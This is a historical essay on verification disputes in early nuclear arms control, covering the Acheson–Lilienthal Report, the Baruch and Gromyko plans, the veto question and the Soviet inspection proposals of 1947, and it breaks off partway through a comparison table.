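# Verification Disputes in Early Nuclear Arms Control, from the Baruch Plan to the Limited Test Ban Treaty

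## What had to be verified, and why the two sides disagreed

Between 1946 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, with long interruptions, over the control of nuclear weapons. They began with proposals to abolish the bomb and ended with a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Britain, which exploded its first bomb in 1952, took part for most of that time, and several UN bodies hosted the talks. The two sides repeatedly disagreed about verification, or how each government could know that the other was keeping its word. American negotiators generally wanted foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, but Soviet negotiators generally regarded such inspectors as spies. The US State Department's official history of the 1963 agreement, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, ranks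 verification as the most persistent barrier to a test ban, though this is the judgement of one party to the dispute.

### Verification and monitoring

Verification is the whole process of judging whether a party is keeping an agreement, from gathering evidence to interpreting it and deciding whether it is sufficient. Monitoring is only the gathering of evidence, by instruments, inspectors or intelligence services. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes the same distinction. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international personnel to the inspected state's territory. National technical means are a state's own instruments, such as satellites, aircraft and seismographs (which record ground tremors), that it uses without entering the other state's territory. The phrase came into use only in the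 1970s, and UNIDIR notes that it has also been a euphemism for everything a state learns through its intelligence services.

Verification includes both monitoring what a government does and judging whether it has kept its promises. For example, if a government has promised to use a nuclear reactor only for electricity, another government can monitor the reactor by national technical means, such as satellite photographs that show how often the plume above the cooling towers stops. A reactor that shuts down every few weeks to change its fuel may well be making material for bombs. Foreign inspectors can also monitor the reactor through on-site inspection, counting the fuel rods and comparing the count with the operator's ledger. If the count is three rods short, somebody still has to decide whether a clerk made a mistake or the government broke its promise, and whether three rods are enough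 to worry about.

That decision is more political than technical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for members of the US Congress. Instruments cannot resolve every doubt, so political leaders have to judge whether an ambiguous activity poses an unacceptable risk to their country. Two governments can therefore reach different verdicts from the same record. The briefing also notes that states run their satellites and listening stations with or without a treaty, whereas inspectors can enter only under an agreement. The two sides therefore had to bargain over inspection.

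### Materials, weapons and explosions

An atomic bomb works by splitting the atoms of a heavy metal, either uranium-235 or plutonium, in a very fast chain reaction. Mined uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Enrichment plants use the slight difference in weight between the two kinds of atom to raise the share of uranium-235, to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one.

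States test because calculation alone leaves designers unsure of what they have built. When the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in March 1954, its scientists expected a yield (the energy released, measured by the equivalent weight of TNT) of eight million tons but got about fifteen million. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that inventions had piled up and that "the designers want to test them", according to the Soviet minutes (Wilson Center, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, 1961). A test ban would slow the development of new weapons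 but, as Khrushchev also pointed out, would not remove any existing ones.

An outside observer could look for the materials, for the finished weapons or for the explosions, and the three pose very different problems.

Nuclear materials come from mines and large fixed plants, where an inspector with access can weigh what goes in and what comes out. But the same plants can also serve power stations, so finding one proves little about what its owner intends. An inspector who arrives late also cannot reconstruct exactly what a plant produced in earlier years. The Soviet government acknowledged in May 1955 that secret bomb-making might escape any international control.

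Weapons are small, and a state can move and hide them. The more it has, the harder they are to account for. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who advised his country's delegation in the first UN talks, put the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948. He wrote in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that with so few, Washington could not have secretly kept back a significant number even if it had wanted to. Once a country owned thousands, no one could check its declaration. When McCloy raised the matter in 1961, Khrushchev agreed that finding out how many bombs a country had hidden was "impossible to do". McCloy worried that in a disarmed world a single hidden bomb might decide everything.

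Large nuclear explosions in the open air can be detected from far away because they release radioactive debris and pressure waves that travel long distances. The Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin relied on this in October 1956, when he wrote to President Eisenhower that no nuclear explosion could go unrecorded in other countries and that a test ban therefore needed no international control. Eisenhower answered that this was true only of the largest weapons, and that the vast Soviet landmass could screen the rest. His case grew stronger in September 1957, when the United States fired the first underground test whose debris stayed entirely in the rock. Only seismic waves escape from such a test, and earthquakes produce those too. Detecting a seismic event therefore did not establish what had caused it, and much of the later technical dispute was about this gap between detection and identification.

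### An open state and a closed one

The United States was a comparatively open country, and until August 1949 it was the only one with the bomb. The Soviet Union restricted travel, controlled its press and kept the location of its military and industrial sites secret. Both sides had promised in 1958 to stop testing for a time. Arthur Dean, the American delegate at Geneva, discussed that promise in April 1962, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1962). He argued that because America was a "completely open society", Soviet officials knew it had stopped testing, while Washington had no way of knowing whether they had. McCloy had earlier told Khrushchev that the United States could not keep a test secret, and Khrushchev had replied that the Soviet Union could not either.

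Dean was making a debating point, and American openness had limits. Goldschmidt recalls that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb. But the two countries did differ in openness, and secrecy had a different value in each. In Goldschmidt's account, Soviet leaders relied on the secrecy of their sites as protection against an American atomic attack, since bomber crews could not hit a factory they could not find. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. American Heritage (1999), introducing the recollections of Khrushchev's son, called Soviet superpower "a carefully maintained illusion".

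Equal inspection rules would therefore have revealed more about the Soviet Union than about the United States. UNIDIR explains that arms control is usually reciprocal, so a party that wants to inspect another's affairs closely must accept equally close inspection of its own. Much of what an inspector could have learned in the United States was already in print, whereas an inspector in the Soviet Union would have learned things no American knew, including some unrelated to the treaty, and the Soviet government could not have made them secret again.

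This led to a dispute over whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, the United States would have given up its nuclear activities in stages as an international system of control took hold, with the weapons last. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed for the Soviet Union that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then work out methods for ensuring compliance.

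Each side had reason to fear the other's sequence. If the Soviet Union had let in foreign survey teams and the United States had then kept its bombs, Soviet leaders would have faced the same arsenal as before, and the Americans would have known where Soviet factories were. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union had then turned the inspectors away, the United States, which was sending its wartime army home, would have lost its counterweight to the Soviet divisions in Europe without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The Soviet Union was building one, and its first reactor started up in December 1946.

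During the test ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin complained that the West wanted to argue about whether to store a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs, and which brand of mothballs to use, while the bear was still alive in the woods. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the American reply that nobody should go to the trouble of shooting a bear without knowing that the skin will keep. The study gives both sides some credit. Two parties already committed to an agreement have every reason to accept the best inspection available, whereas a search for perfect inspection may never end. But a government that means to do nothing can hide behind a grand principle as easily as behind a demand for foolproof inspection.

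By 1961 the dispute over whether disarmament or inspection should come first had partly become a dispute over what inspectors could count. Khrushchev told McCloy that one could not disarm first and monitor afterwards, and that he would accept inspection everywhere, with no veto, if both sides agreed to general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of national armed forces and their weapons. McCloy explained the remaining difficulty using subtraction. If a country begins with *a* weapons and destroys *b* of them in front of witnesses, it has *a* − *b* left, which nobody can calculate without knowing *a*. To establish *a*, inspectors must examine weapons that the country is still entitled to keep. Later that year the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, refused to allow this, writing that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed "control over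 armaments".

Moscow did sometimes offer inspection. It proposed periodic inspection of nuclear plants in June 1947, and in 1957 it offered to accept control posts (permanent monitoring stations with seismographs and other instruments) on its territory. SIPRI cites a compilation of arms control proposals, running well past 1963, in which 20 of 22 American proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included some intrusive form of monitoring. The two sides differed in emphasis and in the number of proposals they made, but these figures cannot show how many of the offers either government expected the other to accept.

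### The forums and the sequence of events

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946, consisted of the Security Council's members and Canada. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says Soviet diplomats insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards Washington. Within the commission, only Poland sided with the Soviet Union.

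From 1954 to 1957 the main forum was a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission, in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada met in private. The Geneva test ban conference, formally the Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon Tests, opened in October 1958 with only the three nuclear powers taking part. TIME counted 353 meetings before the conference broke up in January 1962. The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, also in Geneva, then took over. It added eight non-aligned states to the two blocs, though France did not take its seat, and the three nuclear powers continued to argue about tests in a subcommittee. The last negotiation took place in Moscow in July 1963, among only those three powers.

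The dates below come mainly from the US State Department, Goldschmidt, and Richards and Zavales.

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan. |
| June 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present rival plans to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. |
| December 1946 | The commission adopts the American plan by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain. |
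| May 1948 | The commission reports that it has reached an impasse. |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| March 1954 | Fallout from the American test at Bikini sickens a Japanese fishing crew and turns testing into a public issue. |
| May 1955 | The Soviet Union puts an end to tests into its disarmament proposals in the UN subcommittee. |
| July 1955 | Eisenhower proposes "Open Skies", mutual inspection from the air. |
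| June 1957 | The Soviet Union offers to accept control posts for a test ban. |
| July–August 1958 | Experts from eight countries, East and West, design a monitoring system in Geneva. |
| October–November 1958 | The Geneva test ban conference opens, and the three nuclear powers begin a moratorium, a pause in testing that rests on declarations alone. |
| December 1959 | Twelve states, the United States and the Soviet Union among them, sign the Antarctic Treaty, which allows inspection across the continent. |
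| May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapses. |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing; the United States follows two weeks later. |
| March 1962 | The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee begins work. |
| Early 1963 | Washington asks for at least seven inspections a year; Moscow will allow no more than three. |
| August 1963 | The three powers sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. |

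## Why the Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected inspection alone

The American plan of June 1946 grew out of a report that five consultants wrote in under eight weeks. In January 1946, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, what safeguards the United States should seek in the coming UN talks. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project; the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant; and John McCloy, who would argue with Khrushchev about inspection fifteen years later. The committee gave the work to a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, executives from the telephone, chemical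 and electrical industries. In March, Byrnes published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, as a basis for discussion, not as government policy.

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. Most people then had in mind a scheme in which each country would develop atomic energy for itself, promise not to build bombs, and admit international inspectors to check. In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the consultants unanimously concluded that this scheme offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". They still called inspection a vital part of any system, but they objected to relying on it alone while governments kept their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors.

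### The case against inspection alone

The board described civil and military work as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", because the same uranium and reactors can be used for power or for bombs. A government could divert material at any stage, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore to the weapon. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. They would have to check the accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Even then, they would have to judge a government's intent, because stored plutonium could later be used in reactors or in bombs.

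Even a government that had signed in good faith would also have a reason to cheat. If it suspected its neighbour of secretly making bombs, it would be tempted to start secret work of its own as insurance. The board called this rivalry "the heart of the difficulty" and thought inspection would make it worse, because every question a foreign inspector asked a factory manager would imply that the manager's government might be lying. The board expected bribes, threats and accusations of both, and thought Americans would resent the prying as much as anyone.

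Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were so large and used so much power that similar plants would be hard to hide. But the board pointed out that no law of nature required enrichment to be done on this scale, and inspectors who had never heard of a smaller method would not know what to look for. Scientists good enough to keep up with the field would not stay in a job auditing other people's work. The board compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads, and contrasted them with the able young people the growing airlines had attracted.

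These arguments vary in strength. The overlap between civil and military work follows from physics, and nobody has found a way to remove it. The claim about recruits rested on an analogy and was too strong. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has since built up a staff of professional inspectors who run no plants. The argument from rivalry is harder to assess because it counts against any agreement between rivals, including one to hand their plants to somebody else.

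### The mine and the pile

To solve this, the board changed what the treaty would prohibit. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report explains the change with two examples, a uranium mine and a plutonium "pile", as reactors were then called.

If a treaty let every country mine uranium for peaceful purposes, finding a mine would not reveal a violation. Inspectors would have to follow the ore to the refinery and the reactor and compare the records at each stage, and even then they would know only what had happened to the ore so far. If only an international agency were allowed to mine uranium, a government mine, which the board called a "red light", would be a violation whatever the ore was for. Inspectors could identify the violation years before anyone could make a bomb from the ore.

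The report applied the same reasoning to plutonium reactors. A government allowed to run them for heat and power could lawfully accumulate plutonium, and only its promise and the inspectors would keep it from making a bomb. If only the agency could run them, a government would break the treaty as soon as it started to build one, whatever it said the reactor was for. Interfering with one of the agency's reactors would be just as clear a signal. The board wanted unmistakable warnings, early enough for other countries to act.

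Mines mattered most because everything else depended on them. The consultants explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of either metal occurred only under special conditions, so the area to search seemed fairly small. This was too optimistic, since prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. The claim that bombs required uranium held up better. The board did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952. But such a device needs an atomic explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

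Forbidding national mines and reactors would provide a clear signal of a violation without strictly requiring an international owner. Oppenheimer came close to conceding this in May 1946. In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) allowed that inspection alone might conceivably work if nations gave up all mining and refining of uranium. He doubted it, partly because inspecting would be so dreary, and he thought that the world would not forgo the benefits of atomic energy for long. International ownership was a way to keep those benefits while forbidding governments to do the dangerous work.

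In *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, his testimony to a committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Oppenheimer (1947) guessed that atomic energy would need thirty to fifty years to add substantially to the world's power supply. A ten-year ban on all large reactors would therefore have had little effect on the world's electricity supply. The board had considered suppressing the subject altogether but rejected the idea because it believed that attempts to suppress inquiry always fail and that the agency needed constructive work to attract good people.

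### The Atomic Development Authority

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The consultants thought a monopoly over all atomic activities would be hard to live under, so they separated dangerous activities from the rest. An activity was dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon. The table is based on the report's lists.

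| Activity | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone |
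| Running small research reactors | Nations, under licence |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Nations, under licence and some supervision |

The Authority would study explosives so that it would be the first to learn if a new material could be used in a bomb. Such a discovery would require moving the line between safe and dangerous activities, and the board said nobody should trust an agency that was not qualified to redraw it. Oppenheimer told the UN committee that the work might occupy a tenth of the world's physicists and chemists.

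The board's plan kept a milder form of inspection. The Authority would own the fuel in licensed reactors, and its lease would give it the right to enter. Its engineers would visit power reactors often, mainly to advise the operators, and would see what was happening there. The consultants expected this to work far better than "any direct attempt to inspect".

### The mistake about denatured material

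Licensed power reactors depended on denaturing, which meant mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element, a form whose atoms have a different weight. The mixture would still run a reactor but would explode badly or not at all. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes. Uranium-235 would be mixed with uranium-238, and only an enrichment plant could separate the two again. For plutonium, the obvious candidate was plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. The stray neutrons it gives off can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

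The board wrote that denatured materials "do not readily lend themselves" to explosives, but added that a government with enough skill could remove the denaturant and that new discoveries might change this assessment. It estimated that a government diverting one power reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Newspapers left out much of this caution, partly because secrecy prevented the board from explaining the denaturing process. TIME called the passage the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan would distribute the "harmless" materials freely.

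Groves then called together twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, and the State Department released their correction on 9 April 1946. They wrote that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself and would in some cases weaken a bomb without preventing one. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but thought it unwise to count on even one year if a country might already have such a plant. In his May article Oppenheimer went further, warning that denaturing was so slight an obstacle for nations already working with atomic energy that relying on it would be "a most dangerous illusion". A year later he told the UN committee that neither he nor any American colleague he knew of could say how useful denaturants would be.

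The answer was not very useful for plutonium. According to the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, American scientists exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in Nevada in 1962, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jones (2013) notes that "reactor-grade" then covered any plutonium with more than about 7 per cent plutonium-240, and that the government has never revealed the exact figure. Regardless of that test, virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a weapon, according to *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, although some are less convenient than others.

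The mistake weakened the list of safe activities more than the case for ownership, since a nationally run mine would have been a warning sign either way. But the Authority would have needed a larger monopoly. The board had estimated that each kilowatt from licensed reactors would require about one more from the Authority's own reactors, which would make the fuel, leaving roughly half of all atomic power open to nations and private firms. If no one could make plutonium safe, the power stations that ran on it also belonged under the Authority's control.

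### Secret mines, seized plants and sovereignty

A ban on national mines would work only if someone could find the mines, so the board wanted the Authority's geologists to survey the world, with a right to return to any region as knowledge improved. In the Soviet Union, foreign geologists with that right would have seen much of what foreign inspectors would have seen. Conant and Groves both thought the board's draft played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital.

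The consultants replied that the search would narrow as the geologists ruled areas out, and that the Authority would know more about uranium deposits than any government did. A government might hide one mine or one plant, but making a bomb, starting from the mining of ore, required so many large undertakings that the effort "should be impossible to hide". If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to open the site. The board admitted that this idea raised "a host of questions".

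The Soviet bomb programme gives some reason to think that such an effort can be hidden. In 1945 Bush and Conant guessed that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought twenty more likely. It took four, but the gap between the estimates shows how little the Americans could see from outside. The Authority, however, would have had surveyors in the country.

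A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its soil. The board conceded that any United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small. The board estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war.

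That year would help only if other countries used it. They could seize the plants on their own soil and start making bombs too, which would restart the arms race from a more equal position. Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan describes enforcement as resting more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch later tried to fix this by adding penalties that no veto could block. The balance would also not have existed at the start, when the big plants were all American. The consultants assured their own government, in a sentence Soviet officials could also read, that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

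The plan also asked governments to give up far more than inspection would have. Inspection would have required them to open their uranium mines to foreigners, whereas the Authority would have taken the mines over. The Authority's plutonium reactors would also have produced large amounts of electricity, and it would have allocated them among countries according to the military balance rather than the need for power. Oppenheimer answered in his May article that the plan amounted to world government in one field only, with a surrender of sovereignty "sufficient, but not more than sufficient" for the purpose, and that any state could refuse to join.

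By January 1948 Oppenheimer was less hopeful. In *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), he called the plan "a radical solution" that needed mutual trust to have any substance, and admitted that Americans would give up their own advantage only reluctantly. He also wrote that less radical steps might have been adequate with a less secretive rival. The need for trust is a serious difficulty for the board's argument. The board had turned to international ownership because rivals could not trust one another enough for inspection to work, but ownership required those rivals to trust a common agency with their mines and reactors. The Soviet government refused, and its 1947 offer of periodic inspection left the plants in national hands, which the board had already judged inadequate.

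## The failure of the Baruch Plan and the United Nations talks, 1946 to 1948

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present American policy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch, a financier of 75, had advised presidents of both parties. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that the administration wanted someone whom senators would trust with atomic secrets. Baruch did not want to read out other people's work, and he complained that the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had made him a "messenger boy". He chose bankers and a mining engineer for his delegation. The report's consultants declined to serve under him, partly so that they could still oppose him openly.

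The talks that followed centered on three questions that many accounts treat as one: who could punish a violator, whether international controls or the destruction of bombs should come first, and how much access foreign inspectors would have. A government could compromise on one without compromising on the others. For example, the Soviet Union could have given up its veto over punishment while still refusing to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States could have set a date for destroying its bombs while still insisting on inspections.

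### What Baruch and Gromyko proposed

Baruch presented his plan to the commission on 14 June 1946 (full text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the international Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences, ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's staff. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto such a penalty. Baruch wanted to end that right for atomic offences, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

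Baruch's other changes were smaller. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership of mines, so he proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with details that would vary by deposit. He warned that the public had overestimated the value of denaturing. He also demanded, more plainly than the consultants had, that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country.

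The Baruch Plan's order of steps came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants' first draft of the report said little about stages beyond an initial survey of raw materials, but Acheson's committee insisted that they say more. Vannevar Bush argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. General Groves wanted the stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, but gave in because otherwise somebody else would have written the passage.

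In Baruch's version, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists at the start. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments for violations were in place, and Baruch gave no date for this.

Andrei Gromyko replied on 19 June with two draft resolutions. The first was for a convention, open to all states and without a time limit, that would ban making or using atomic weapons. Its members would destroy their bombs within three months of ratifying it and, within six months, pass laws to punish violations as crimes against humanity. The second would have set up two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to make states comply. Goldschmidt called enforcement by national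 law "the very opposite of international inspection", since each government would police itself.

Gromyko later objected to that reading. According to the N.Z. Press Association report *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting of the commission's control committee at the end of July that the Security Council would also act against violators and could impose sanctions. This answered the complaint that the Soviet plan had no international enforcement, but the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over any sanctions.

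### Who could punish a violator

The United States had insisted on a veto a year earlier. While diplomats were drafting the UN Charter, American officials looked for a way to let the Security Council overrule a great power. They gave up because the administration would not let an outside body send American troops into action without its consent. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the UN. Baruch was now asking every permanent member, including the United States, to give up the veto on atomic energy.

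Baruch argued that there would be no time to debate. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had made much the same estimate but had left penalties out of their report. When Baruch's team met the consultants and Acheson's committee, both groups unanimously opposed writing penalties into the plan as unworkable. Baruch also asked the military chiefs. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air force liked the idea. Truman sided with Baruch.

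The veto arguably mattered little. The consultants had assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war. One of them imagined a dictator in "Ruritania" whose soldiers throw out the Authority's staff and seize its plant. When the other countries get no satisfactory answer, they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first. If the violator were the Soviet Union, a Security Council vote would not make it submit, nor would a veto stop the United States from fighting. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets states defend themselves against an armed attack, and an American memorandum of July 1946 suggested getting around the veto legally by having the treaty define "armed attack" broadly enough to cover some of the preparations for an atomic one.

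This argument is stronger when a great power breaks the treaty than when a smaller country does. A permanent member could have used its veto to protect an ally in Ruritania's position. It could also have blocked penalties short of war, such as a trade embargo, which depend on many countries acting together.

The veto would also have protected a government that had done nothing wrong. Most members of the Security Council leaned towards Washington. Without a veto, they could have found the Soviet Union guilty on disputed evidence and given a UN mandate to an American attack while the United States still had its bombs. Soviet leaders had reason to fear this even if they expected that any real punishment would mean war. Gromyko said that abandoning unanimity among the great powers would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal".

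Baruch's demand was also easy for Soviet diplomats to attack. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on early arms control negotiations at the State Department and thought the demand had allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter, which every member had signed, and say less about why his government did not want inspectors.

Soviet delegates made a small concession in 1947, when they proposed an amendment under which the control body would decide inspection matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The commission rejected it. Bechhoefer thought that Western negotiators should have asked which cases these were, since this would have moved the argument from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for the missed opportunity, but Baruch had resigned by then. Even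 if the amendment had settled the dispute over the veto, the two sides would still have disagreed about inspectors and about when the United States would destroy its bombs.

### Which step came first

Soviet delegates repeatedly asked when the United States would give up its atomic bombs. The majority answered that this would happen at whatever stage "would clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone. Truman had written to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. In a speech that October, Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices by disarming.

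The majority plan left the UN Atomic Energy Commission to decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin. At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let in the surveyors and then trust a body dominated by countries friendly to the United States to decide when the United States had to disarm.

The Soviet proposal to ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls had an equally serious gap. Soviet delegates admitted that nobody could guarantee the second agreement, so the United States would have given up its weapons in return for a promise to negotiate.

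In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), Dmitri Manuilsky, who represented Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, defended the Soviet position that a ban on atomic weapons should come before controls. If Chicago decided to stop the slaughter of cattle, he said, it would ban slaughter and then check that people obeyed. The butchers, hoping to avoid the ban, would propose that the city first take control of the ore used to make their knives. Manuilsky added that when governments had discussed banning chemical warfare, nobody had demanded control of the chemical industry's raw materials first.

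The comparison between Gromyko's convention and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 is weaker than it looks. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that the Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their ownership. A government that kept its own gas could retaliate against anyone who broke the rule, so it had less need of inspectors. Gromyko's convention would have taken away the means of retaliation, leaving a country that obeyed it defenceless against one that cheated.

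By 1947 the delegates could not agree on what destroying a bomb meant. The commission's first report used the word "disposal", meaning that technicians would take the bombs apart and put the uranium or plutonium to peaceful use. A Soviet amendment called for "destruction" and left out the material inside. The American delegate replied that this material was the real danger. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy it, but refused to discuss controlling the material separately from destroying the bombs. The delegates then failed to write a resolution because they could not define "destruction".

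A timetable might have narrowed the gap, for instance by tying the destruction of a certain number of bombs to completing a certain part of the survey, but the American delegation never offered one. In its last report, the commission said that working out such details would serve no purpose until the two sides agreed on principles.

### The vote of December 1946

At the end of 1946 Baruch decided, with Truman's support, to make the Soviet Union take a clear position. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on a report that contained the main points of the American plan. Ten members voted for it and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft.

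The Soviet Union abstained when the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on its first report, and the report passed. Many accounts wrongly describe this as a Soviet veto in the Security Council. No member had a veto in the commission, which adopted its second report in September 1947 although the Soviet Union voted against it. The commission could only make recommendations, and its first report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. Accounts also differ on the date of the vote. The US Department of Energy gives 31 December, probably because the letter sending the report to the Council carries that date.

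Baruch resigned soon afterwards, and Frederick Osborn, a corporate executive, took over the negotiations. In March 1947 the Security Council sent the subject back to the commission and asked for another report. Robert Oppenheimer, among others, now wanted the United States to leave the talks because he was convinced that the Soviet Union would never give up its secrecy. America's allies advised against leaving.

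### The Soviet proposals of June 1947

Western diplomats and their scientific advisers spent the spring and summer of 1947 turning the American plan into something like a working constitution. After many sessions on the question, they decided that the proposed international agency should not own uranium still in the ground. Goldschmidt recalls that the Americans never considered carrying out the plan without the Soviet Union, and so knew that the work was unrealistic.

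Gromyko told the Security Council that international ownership was "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the agency interfere in the internal life of states. In July 1946 he had said that inspection was also irreconcilable with sovereignty. On 11 June 1947 he changed his position and offered inspection without international ownership.

Under the new Soviet proposals, governments would keep their mines and plants, and an International Control Commission within the Security Council system would inspect them. Its inspectors, drawn from many countries, could enter any facility that mined, made, stored or used atomic materials, weigh and analyse the materials, check them against the accounts, and demand explanations from the government. Control would begin at all such facilities at the same time, so that no country's mines would be inspected before another's reactors.

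Under the Soviet proposal, inspectors would visit at intervals. When the British delegate asked for details, Gromyko's delegation ruled out a continuous presence, saying that "it would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management". Between visits, the Control Commission could send a special investigation only if it suspected a violation of the ban on atomic weapons. It could recommend action against a violator to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

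The table compares these proposals with the majority plan as it stood in late 1947, based on Goldschmidt and Wu.

| Subject | Majority plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that make bomb material | The agency owns and runs them | Governments own and run them |
| Uranium | Belongs to the agency once mined; quotas limit mining | Stays in national hands; inspectors check stocks |
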